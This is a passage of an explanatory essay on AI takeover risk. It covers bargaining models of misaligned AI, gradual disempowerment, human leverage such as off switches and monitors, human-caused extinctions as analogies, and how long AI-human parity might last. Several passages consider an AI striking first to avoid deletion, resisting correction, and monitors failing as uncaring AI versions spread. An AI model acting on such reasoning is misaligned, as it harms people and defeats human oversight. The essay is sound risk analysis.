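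That result depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become worth more to it relative to their worth to people. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has such a goal, whereas one that wants a thousand has no use for more steel once it has made them. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of parameter values. Where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

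The requirement also stops rising if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. If capability grows tenfold and needs fall to a tenth, κ*h* stays the same, and so does the minimum. But people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those amounts only so far.

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the strong take from the weak. An AI stronger than every human takes everything if more resources would always help it, and leaves some if its wants are limited. Gans adds that gaining power uses resources, so the AI would keep taking from increasingly strong opponents only while each step brought in more than it used, and it might stop before it had everything.

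A limited goal doesn't by itself make an AI safe, though. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might use enormous resources to check, for a tiny increase in confidence. To be safe, an AI would also have to stop checking once it was nearly sure.

### Whether people would still be worth hiring

Some writers expect people to stay useful even to AI that does every job better, because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone for work you do better yourself if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of an AI that produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient, compared with $200 for a human doctor. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical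 engineering, it is better to use it there and let the human see the patient. Smith argues that even very cheap computing wouldn't change this, because a richer world would find more valuable things to do with it.

Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to a misaligned AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so its chips would always have a use. Steering a robot to repair its servers would take computing power away from that search, so it might instead have a person do the repairs in exchange for something it can easily produce, perhaps a vaccine formula.

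This argument works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as AI chips. If it is short of energy instead, a human worker uses energy that the AI could use to do the same job more efficiently. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Smith makes the same exception and shows that people could lose resources without anyone seizing them. The owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agricultural businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Motor vehicles displaced working horses in a similar way, by making better use of the land and labour that horses needed.

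Smith thinks chips are more likely to remain the limit. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy makes chips expensive. But this pattern comes from factories that people designed and run, and an AI with its own factories might remove that limit. Smith also expects governments to stop AI from taking too much energy, and in a 2026 introduction to the essay he recommends laws to limit data centres' use of land and energy. Such laws make sense if people own the AI and can enforce them, as Smith assumes, but a far stronger AI could ignore them.

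Even useful people might earn too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs or any particular level of pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that it doesn't determine who receives the gains. In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means only that the AI's independence is below 1. If human work adds 3 percent to the AI's output and people need 10 percent of resources, the AI won't pay them enough.

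Competition between AI systems could raise wages, but never above the value of what people add. Competition between workers would lower wages, because if an AI can get the same work from any of several groups, they will undercut one another until each earns no more than it would have without a deal.

Comparative advantage explains why an AI might want human work, such as repairing its servers, but not why it would pay for that work if it could force people to do it.

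### Whether an AI with nothing to fear would leave people alone

In the discussion under the essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans today. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason to oppose them. Because they have no such power, there is nothing to gain by attacking them.

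The risk of being deleted gives a moderately powerful AI a reason to strike first and kill people in self-defence, but that reason disappears once nobody can delete it. The AI may therefore be more dangerous to people while it is still weak enough for them to threaten it.

But an AI could also harm people because it wants what they have. Barnett doubts that AI would treat people the way people treat wild animals, which they often kill by clearing forests and building roads, without meaning them any harm. He thinks AI would create so much wealth that people could still have something like a comfortable retirement, even if they did badly in bargaining. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have. An AI with insatiable goals can't, because it always has a use for more land and energy.

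A critic in the same discussion expects less from bargaining. If AI systems cared nothing for people, they could all gain by agreeing to take everything people own. People could offer a share to avoid a fight, but the AIs would demand more as the fight became less risky for them. In the end, the critic suggests, the AIs might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. This offer is an extreme version of what the bargaining model predicts when one side has almost no chance of winning and can do almost no damage.

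People might also remain dangerous in a way that hunter-gatherers are not. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another with different goals, which might seriously threaten the first. In a model by Gans, a paperclip-making AI refuses to create a second AI that specialises in gaining power, because the second would grow stronger and take all the resources. Gans finds this reassuring because the paperclip maker limits its own power, though his conclusion assumes that an AI can improve only by building separate, specialised systems that it can't control. But the same fear would give the AI a reason to stop people from building a rival.

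A far stronger AI wouldn't have to kill anyone to stop people from building a rival. Advanced chips come from large factories, so an AI that controlled those factories and the existing data centres would make a rival very hard to build. People would be disempowered but would survive. The AI would have a reason to kill them only if supervising them permanently took more resources than exterminating them, or if it wouldn't accept even a small risk of missing a secret project. The danger of a rival is therefore a much better reason to predict disempowerment than extinction.

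### Whether sparing people would cost too little to matter

The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could build across the solar system might leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing, so even an AI that cared about them very slightly might spare them.

Whether this works depends on what kind of goal the AI has. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, using the Earth would add the same number of paperclips even after it had reached the rest of the solar system. They would be a tiny fraction of its total, but it would value them just as much. So if its concern for people was too weak to save them when it had only the Earth, it would still be too weak.

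An AI whose wants are nearly satisfied would treat the Earth differently. Suppose the whole solar system is worth 100 to it, on the scale where people's former welfare is 0.63, and reaching more resources doesn't raise that figure. If people need a billionth of the total, the AI loses 0.0000001 by leaving it to them. A weight on human welfare of less than one in a million is then enough for the AI to do so.

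An AI that did not care about people would still spare the last survivors if hunting them down used more resources than it was worth, though it could first take most of what they had.

People would be most in an AI's way early on, while it was still building its first factories. It would start on Earth, where people's land, farms and power stations make up a large part of what it could use, and it would need a great deal of energy and material to get into space. An AI that planned to spare people would have to grow more slowly in that period, when delay might seem most harmful to its plans.

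An AI's slight care for people would also help them only if it were care for the right thing. For example, the AI might have learned to value people's reported satisfaction instead of their actual welfare, which would weaken its concern for them. Mohseni calculates that an AI that put a weight of 0.94 on a measure that responded only half as strongly as real welfare would bargain like one with a weight of about 0.89. An AI that cared a little about humans existing might also be satisfied with keeping a few thousand of them in a reserve.

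People who want a say in their future need more from an AI than food and shelter. Suppose they value being able to correct the AI as much as they value everything they consume. Suppose also that the AI has a limited goal, which it will fully achieve if they leave it alone. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it must put a weight of at least 0.17 on human welfare to accept correction 10 percent of the time, and at least 0.67 to accept it every time. These thresholds don't rise with capability, but they are far above one in a million, so an AI that cares only slightly about people is much more likely to keep them alive than to leave them in charge.

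Competition between AI systems could also gradually eliminate that care. If each version of an AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, a version that leaves people a tenth will grow more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. Mohseni finds that the uncaring versions spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. Monitors who caught half of them and confiscated 40 percent of the resources of those caught would be enough, since the average loss would be 20 percent. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less effective as uncaring versions spread. In this example, the uncaring versions take over once they are more than half the population.

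This problem is smaller if people need very little. A version that gives up a billionth of its resources grows almost as fast as one that gives up nothing, so a tiny penalty on the second would remove its advantage.

### Losing control without an attack

In all these cases, an AI decides what to do with people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people.

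AI could end that dependence. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Most people earn the money they spend by working. If AI does the work instead, they will lose much of that income unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale, and businesses will have less reason to produce what people want.

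Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace people with AI, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may go out of business. Employers also don't have to pay AI systems a minimum wage. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which makes AI more necessary.

The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle within public institutions. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skill to make those decisions, and eventually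 can't challenge the AI's.

Disempowerment might look like success for a long time, because people could grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. This could end in extinction, even if nobody planned it.

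The replacement of people by AI matters for the thesis about war because it doesn't require AI to be far stronger than humanity, only cheaper and faster than the people it replaces. Humans might be able to win a fight against AI for most of the process and never see a reason to start one.

One weakness of the argument is that people can have influence without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, own property and receive pensions. They may be a misleading example, because the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to retire themselves. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison. Mohseni cites research showing that states tend to be less accountable if they depend little on their citizens' taxes. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so strong institutions may survive the loss of that dependence. Even oil states need human police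 and soldiers, so none of them shows what happens when a government needs nobody.

It is also unclear who would end up in control. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the economy would serve the owners, and a few people would rule. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too quickly, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise it, so power could pass to the systems themselves. That might happen, but an economy would serve goals that no human wanted only if some AI systems or automated companies pursued such goals with their own resources. The argument may therefore depend on misaligned AI more than it first appears to. For people who own nothing, the two outcomes might feel much the same, but taxes and limits on ownership could help against a small elite and would do little against AI that nobody controlled.

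A slow process also gives people time to notice and react. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. People can have influence without supervising every decision, as long as they can challenge the important ones and change the rules. By this standard, a government that lets AI run its tax system has not lost control if it could still take the job back, which in practice depends on whether it has kept the necessary staff and knowledge.

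We can learn little about whole institutions from evidence about how people use AI today. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of AI chatbots. Following an AI's advice isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes disempowering if it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. The paper warns that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values. Individual habits could plausibly affect society this way, but an unhealthy reliance on a chatbot is very different from losing control of a government.

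### Keeping leverage while people still have it

A government that can no longer run without AI has given up leverage, whether or not any AI intended this. Mohseni therefore recommends measuring how much AI still depends on people, as well as how capable it is. The key measure is how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI uses still requires human work. An AI that could pass every exam would still need people if it couldn't replace a failed electrical transformer, while a less capable AI with its own repair robots might not need them.

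Once an AI is fully independent, people's only remaining leverage is the damage they can do to it. They could preserve some by keeping data centres within reach and making sure that essential services can run while AI is switched off. But an AI that feels threatened by this has more reason to strike first. It would be safer if people could do serious harm only in response to an attack, though that is difficult to arrange because an off switch can be used at any time.

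Who holds the leverage also matters. Control of advanced chips could restrain an AI, but the benefits might go only to the people who controlled them. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is about 92 percent independent. For everyone else to be better off than before, the AI has to put a weight of 0.81 on human welfare when it is only half independent. The difference comes from Mohseni's assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

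Laws could spread the benefits more widely, but somebody has to enforce them. If people no longer can, the enforcer must be another AI or a restriction built into the AI itself, and either would have to be aligned with people. Mohseni therefore treats human leverage as a way to gain time for work on alignment and on promises that a stronger AI couldn't break. Competition could use up that time quickly, because each company that replaces its last human technicians saves money for itself but reduces people's shared leverage.

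## What extinctions caused by humans do and do not show

Humans are far more powerful than other animals, so how they treat other species is an obvious comparison for how a far more powerful AI might treat people. Bengio and colleagues think humanity facing a superintelligence would resemble a native species facing an invasive one, because companies are designing AI to do what people do. They also point out that human activity is causing a mass extinction that nobody intended.

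The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, counts roughly 900 species that have died out since 1500. The true number is higher, because many species disappeared before anyone had described them. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) uses the same list to calculate that about 47 percent of living mammals weighing at least 10 kilograms are threatened. None of these losses was a war, since the animals could not wage one. But people caused them in different ways, and some of those ways are closer than others to what an AI might do.

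### Hunting for meat, fat and feathers

Steller's sea cow was a giant relative of the manatee. Europeans discovered it in 1741, and *An integrated system to assess marine extinctions* reports that hunters wiped it out in less than 30 years. The last population lived around the Commander Islands, east of Kamchatka, where sailors, and traders who had come for furs, killed the animals for meat and fat.

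Sharko and colleagues, in *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct*, found little genetic diversity in the last population of Steller's sea cows and argue that the species began to decline before people reached the region. A critique, *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context*, replies that animals from the Commander Islands may not represent the whole species. In either case, the hunters of the 1700s killed the last of a small, isolated group, which is much easier than eliminating a widespread species.

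The great auk is a harder case to dismiss. This flightless seabird lived all around the North Atlantic, perhaps in its millions, when European sailors began hunting it intensively in about 1500. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, studied DNA from 41 birds and found no sign that the species was at risk before then, though they note that DNA can miss a rapid decline. They also simulated 350 years of hunting, starting with 2 million birds and using assumptions that favoured survival:

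| Birds killed each year | Eggs taken each year | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | About 26,000 | 0% |
| 200,000 | About 26,000 | 79% |
| 210,000 | About 26,000 | 100% |
| 210,000 | None | 71% |

A small increase in the catch makes the difference between survival and extinction because the hunters take the same number of birds every year. Once the population starts to shrink, that number is a growing share of what remains, so the population shrinks faster. Hunters could therefore have destroyed the species without ever killing much more than a tenth of its original number in a year. When Thomas and colleagues used the higher natural death rate of the razorbill, the great auk's closest living relative, they found that the great auk could withstand a catch of only about 40,000 birds a year at most.

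No single crew could have saved the great auk by holding back, because other crews would have taken the birds instead. Scarcity often protects a hunted species, since the last few animals aren't worth the effort to find. But museums and private collectors wanted great auks more as they became rare. In June 1844, hunters on the Icelandic island of Eldey killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a collection. Using reported sightings, Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues estimate in *When dates disagree* (2026) that some birds may have survived in the northwest Atlantic until about 1860.

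### Clearing land and introducing animals

North America may have had 3 to 5 billion passenger pigeons in the early 1800s, which would have made them the most numerous birds in the world. They disappeared in about 50 years. According to the Natural History Museum's *Passenger pigeon*, the most important cause was probably the loss of the forests whose nuts they ate. By the late 1800s, settlers had destroyed almost half of the native forest in the United States for timber and farmland. People also shot the pigeons for food, stuffed pillows with their feathers and kept pigs that ate the same nuts. Someone shot the last reliably recorded wild bird in 1900, and the last captive one died in Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

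The pigeons' huge numbers protected them less than one might expect, because they all depended on the same forests and on each other. They didn't defend their nests, and they survived predators by living in flocks so large that the losses hardly mattered. When the flocks shrank, this stopped working. *All gone* (2014) describes a genetic study which found that the population had repeatedly fallen to as few as tens of millions of birds and recovered to as many as 5 billion. Robert Zink, one of the researchers, thinks the difference the last time was that people were there.

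The dodo, a flightless bird that nested on the ground, lived only on the island of Mauritius. Dutch sailors landed there in 1598, and the last widely accepted sighting was in 1662. People ate some dodos, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came on their ships probably did more harm by eating the eggs. Few people lived on the island at the time, so the dodo's extinction did not depend on humans outnumbering it. The dingo may have done similar harm on the Australian mainland. Svenning and colleagues note that the Tasmanian devil and the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, vanished there at about the time people introduced the dingo, and that both survived in Tasmania.

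People cut down American forests and brought rats to Mauritius without intending to wipe out passenger pigeons or dodos. The equivalent for AI would be a system that covered farmland with solar panels, or let its factories poison the air, because it had no reason to prevent the harm to people.

### Deliberate eradication

The clearest cases of intended extinction are the viruses that cause smallpox and rinderpest, a deadly disease of cattle. The World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. An international programme to eradicate rinderpest began in 1994, after decades of vaccination. The last known outbreak was in 2001, and governments declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

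Both viruses had weaknesses that the campaigns could exploit. Vaccines gave lasting protection, and smallpox infected only humans, so vaccinating everyone around each patient stopped it from spreading. Wanting to eradicate a disease was not enough without a method that worked everywhere. A global campaign against malaria began in 1955 and ended in 1969 with far less success, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides.

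Of all animal extinctions, the thylacine's comes closest to being intended. The Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. But most farmers probably cared more about protecting their sheep than about eliminating the species, and disease and habitat loss may have contributed to the extinction.

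Campaigns against widespread, adaptable animals have often failed. In late 1932, Australia sent soldiers with two machine guns to stop emus from damaging wheat farms in Western Australia. The birds scattered into small groups, and the soldiers claimed fewer than 1,000 kills out of perhaps 20,000 birds before the government withdrew them. By contrast, the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island died out within a few decades after Europeans arrived, so living across a whole continent seems to have helped mainland emus survive. But the army made very little effort in 1932, and farmers later killed many more emus for bounties, so the episode does not show that emus could have survived a determined attempt to exterminate them.

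Rats are a better test because people have tried much harder to remove them. In 2011, conservationists dropped poison bait across Henderson Island in the South Pacific, where 50,000 to 100,000 rats were eating the chicks of rare seabirds. They killed about 99.9 percent of the rats. The 60 to 80 survivors bred, and the population recovered within a few years. A similar campaign succeeded on South Georgia, a much larger island. It took several years, and the rats could not escape from the island.

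### The disappearance of the largest mammals

Most of the recent extinctions happened on islands, whereas humans also live on continents. The loss of large animals at the end of the last ice age is harder to dismiss as a comparison because it affected whole continents. Svenning and colleagues count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial.

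If humans caused these extinctions, they did so with a small population. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature*, cites estimates that the world's hunter-gatherers may have numbered at most half the population of present-day London. They did not plan to exterminate any species, and they were destroying their own food supply.

The evidence that humans caused these extinctions is largely their timing. The extinctions happened mainly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia but began only about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas. Madagascar lost its giant birds about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its giant birds about 600 years ago. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, notes that extinctions around the world correlate with people's arrival, although researchers still disagree about how much hunting contributed.

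Climate change is the main rival explanation. Svenning and colleagues object that earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not selectively kill large animals. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for about 18 million years, through many major changes in climate, before disappearing. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared countries worldwide and found that human history explained the severity of the losses better than climate did.

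The evidence from North America is less clear. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of how many people and large animals were alive. They found that between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell as temperatures fell but had no relationship to human numbers. They also set out two older objections to the hunting theory. Archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals, and some species seem to have vanished before people arrived or long afterwards.

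Neither side's evidence is decisive. Critics replied that no accurate measure of population exists for this period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) responded to them. Even perfect data might show no correlation between human numbers and a species' decline, because a steady number of hunters could wear down a slow-breeding species over centuries. Surovell's simulation is a reason for caution about species that seem to have vanished before people arrived. The first people in a region are few and leave little behind, so archaeologists tend to date their arrival too late.

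The cause may also differ between species. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) links three North American cases to hunting and five to climate. Some of the evidence that people killed these animals has weakened. In Australia, researchers had read a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo as a sign of butchery, but *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried out or fossilised.

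The global pattern of extinctions makes a large human role likely, even if climate contributed in some places. If so, small groups of people can wipe out a widespread species without intending to. But the process was slow, with losses in a single region often spread over thousands of years.

### The Neanderthals

The species that humans have driven extinct so far were all much less intelligent than humans. Neanderthals are the closest example of a rival that could have organised and fought back, since they made tools, used fire and hunted in groups. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe.

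Researchers disagree about why Neanderthals died out. Modern humans may have been better at finding food, had larger networks of allies or brought new diseases. They may also have killed Neanderthals, but there is almost no direct evidence that the two fought. The climate was also unstable, and Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups that could have died out through inbreeding and bad luck even without a rival. Some Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa get about 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

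If competition was the main cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, a small disadvantage could have been enough. Suppose there were 10,000 Neanderthals and their number fell by 0.2 percent a year, or one person a year for every 500. Nobody would have noticed much change in their lifetime, but after about 4,600 years only one Neanderthal would be left.

This possibility would count against the thesis that comparable strength leads to war and that only a far stronger side can win without one. A Neanderthal could probably fight as well as a modern human, yet modern humans replaced Neanderthals, perhaps without anything we would call a war. We know too little about what happened to rely on this case heavily, but it fits the argument about gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces people without first being able to defeat them.

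### The species that people kept

A list of extinctions leaves out the species that grew in number under human rule. Cattle are the most successful large example. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, but there are now well over a billion cattle because people want milk, meat and leather. Farmers still decide when cattle breed and when they die. People in the same position under AI would have avoided extinction but not disempowerment.

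This kind of protection also ends when the usefulness does. Mohseni gives two examples, a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* and the working horse. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, but it lost them completely after acquiring another way to do the work it still needed from them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. Farmers stopped breeding replacements and sold many of their animals for slaughter, though nobody had set out to eliminate horses.

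The number of American horses later recovered to several million, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. The recovery is more encouraging, but it depended on what people happened to like. The comparison with humans is also limited, because owners controlled how many foals were born, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Losing jobs to AI would not reduce the human population in the same way unless people also lost the means to support a family, or AI took control of whether they had children.

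Other species survive because people care about them. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's populations of beavers and European bison have grown more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and that there are more than 19 times as many wolves. Wolves kill livestock, and people spent centuries trying to get rid of them, but many Europeans now accept some losses to have them back.

The pink pigeon shows how much human concern can affect a species' survival. It lives on Mauritius, as the dodo did, and *The genome sequence of the Pink Pigeon, Nesoenas mayeri (Prévost, 1843)* attributes its severe decline to habitat loss and invasive species, much the same threats the dodo faced. Around ten birds remained in the wild by 1990, but conservationists bred more in captivity, and there are now several hundred.

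Concern often comes too late, though. The European bison disappeared from the wild in the 1920s and survived only because zoos and private owners had kept a few. According to the Natural History Museum, some people noticed as early as the mid-1700s that passenger pigeons were declining. Public concern about the pigeons helped bring about the United States' first national law to protect wildlife, but it passed only in 1900, the year someone shot the last wild one. Concern is also often too weak. Many people are fond of elephants and tigers, but both are still endangered because other people want their land, tusks or skins.

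### How far the comparison applies to AI

Extinctions caused by humans quite strongly support one part of the argument about AI, that a far stronger side can destroy the other without war or hatred, and without even noticing. But they can't show that AI will become that much stronger than people, or that it will want what people have. Hunters killed animals for meat and feathers, which an AI has no use for. Settlers who cleared forests for farmland are a closer parallel, but only if the AI wants a great deal of land, energy or material.

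People would also be harder to wipe out than most of the species that humans have destroyed because, as the RAND researchers pointed out, they are numerous, adaptable and widely spread. Numbers alone may not protect them, however. The passenger pigeon was also abundant before humans drove it to extinction, and billions of people depend on the same harvests, power grids and trade routes. A collapse of those systems could kill a very large share of humanity, even if isolated communities survived.

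The most important difference is that people can work out what is happening to them. They could identify a dangerous AI, agree on a response and attack its data centres, whereas passenger pigeons could not trace their losses to the railway and the timber trade or organise against them. This advantage depends on people recognising the danger in time. The slow response to the passenger pigeon's decline is discouraging, because Americans could see the flocks shrinking and nothing prevented them from acting.

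The comparison is less reassuring if an AI intends to cause human extinction. When humans drove species toward extinction as a by-product of other activities, the decline usually took decades or centuries and often left a few survivors that someone could protect. An AI trying to eliminate humans would plan for survivors. The campaign against smallpox is a closer comparison than any hunt. It took ten years from the start of the intensified effort to the last natural infection, against a target that could not think. Humans would resist and hide, but an AI might also work much faster than the World Health Organization did. Humans have never deliberately eradicated an intelligent species that lived all over the world, so the record gives no useful estimate of how long an AI's attempt would take or whether it would succeed.

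The number of AIs also matters. Rival crews destroyed the great auk partly because no crew could protect the supply alone. A single AI that valued people for some purpose could preserve as many as it wanted, as a farmer does with a herd. Competing AIs might use up the land and energy that people need even if each preferred that people survive.

Any probability drawn from these cases depends on which species are counted. The International Union for Conservation of Nature has assessed more than 170,000 species, and the roughly 900 extinctions recorded since 1500 are about half a percent of that total. Among the largest plant-eating land mammals, the loss over a much longer period was 81 percent. Most species in the first group are small and have nothing that people want, while the large mammals were valuable to hunters, needed a lot of space and bred slowly. People also breed slowly and occupy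 much of the world's best land, so the lower figure is probably too low for them. But people may be able to confine AI systems or cut off their supplies, which mammoths could not do to hunters, and this is a good reason not to adopt the higher figure either.

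## How long humans and AI would be of comparable strength

AI could go from much weaker than humanity to much stronger within a few years. If the two sides stay near parity for decades, they will have many occasions to go to war or make a deal. If parity lasts only a few weeks, AI may be far ahead before either side has prepared to fight, and a one-sided takeover becomes a greater danger than war.

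### From relative strength to the odds of winning

To estimate how long parity would last, we need a rule that turns relative strength into a chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function, and they use it for lobbying, lawsuits and sport as well as war. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe the most common version, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to a power *m*:

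*p* / (1 − *p*) = (AI's strength / humans' strength)^*m*

If AI is twice as strong as humanity and the exponent *m* is 1, its odds of winning are 2 to 1, so its probability of winning, *p*, is 0.67. If *m* is 3, its odds are 8 to 1 and *p* is 0.89. When *m* is close to zero, each side has a nearly even chance, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls *m* the decisiveness parameter. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) notes that conventional war fits a function in which extra force greatly improves the odds of winning, while guerrilla war fits one in which it helps little.

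Suppose rough parity begins when AI has a 10 percent chance of winning and ends when it has a 90 percent chance. Over that period, its odds of winning rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. If *m* is 1, AI's strength relative to humanity's must also grow 81-fold, which takes about 6.3 doublings. If *m* is 3, it has to grow only about 4.3-fold, which takes about 2.1 doublings.

| *m* | Growth in relative strength needed | Months if it doubles every 4 months | Months if it doubles every year |
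|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,561-fold | 51 | 152 |
| 1 | 81-fold | 25 | 76 |
| 3 | 4.3-fold | 8.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 2.5 | 8 |

These figures are only an illustration. No published index measures AI's power in the sense of *p*, so nobody knows how fast that power is growing. Four months is roughly the recent doubling time of one measure of AI's ability to complete long tasks, and that ability may have little to do with winning a war.

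The value of *m* is also a guess. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate these functions from real conflicts. One of the two main data sets covers battles from 1600 to 1989, but most of them lasted a day or less.

Arreguín-Toft's figures on unequal wars allow a crude estimate. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of wars in which its opponent was at least five times as strong. If every opponent had been exactly five times as strong, *m* would be about 0.57, and larger gaps would make it lower. With a four-month doubling time, parity would then last nearly four years. But his measure of strength leaves out technology, where AI would probably have its advantage. The weaker side also won more often than not when the two sides used different approaches, which no positive value of *m* can produce.

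Only relative strength matters, so parity lasts longer if people grow stronger too. If AI's strength doubled every four months and humanity's doubled every year, the ratio between them would double every six months, and the 25 months in the table would become 38.

Defenders often have an advantage even when the two sides are equally strong. Jia and Skaperdas represent this by multiplying one side's odds by a constant. If defending cut AI's odds of beating people to a quarter of what they would otherwise be, then when *m* is 1, AI would need two more doublings to reach any given chance of winning, so parity would begin eight months later but last just as long.

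A stalemate is also most likely when the two sides are about equally strong. In one version of the function, neither side wins if they perform too similarly in the contest. If that version is set so that equal sides have a one-third chance of stalemate, the chance falls to 13 percent when one side is strong enough to have 9 to 1 odds in the ordinary version. This supports the thesis in one respect, since a long war that ruins both sides is most likely when they are well matched.

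Ewerhart raises a more basic objection to using ratios. Accounts of military practice suggest that each additional soldier should help a side more than the last until it matches its enemy, and less after that. The ratio model doesn't fit this pattern. In 1989, Hirshleifer proposed basing the odds on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead.

With this version, the period of parity could be much shorter. Suppose humans have 100 units and a lead of 22 units gives either side a 90 percent chance of winning. Parity then lasts while AI grows from 78 units to 122, which takes less than three months if AI doubles every four months. If humans had 1,000 units and a 22-unit lead still gave a 90 percent chance of winning, parity would last about eight days. The choice between the two formulas can therefore affect the length of parity as much as the speed of AI progress does.

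### A sudden jump past parity

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The case for a fast takeoff rests on AI improving AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could speed up chip design and production as well as the writing of AI software.

Suppose AI's relative strength takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. If this acceleration starts when parity begins and *m* is 1, parity lasts about 15 months instead of 25. If it starts ten doublings earlier, parity lasts about seven weeks. AI's relative strength would then double infinitely many times within 20 months of the start of the acceleration. That is impossible, so a shortage of, say, chips or electricity would eventually slow the growth, but an AI could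 still pass through parity before then.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

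In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on a technology podcast made about AI, and had people check a sample of the results. They compare the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The two men agree on what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

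Both questions are empirical, so evidence could in principle settle them, but the most informative evidence about a sudden jump would be the jump itself.

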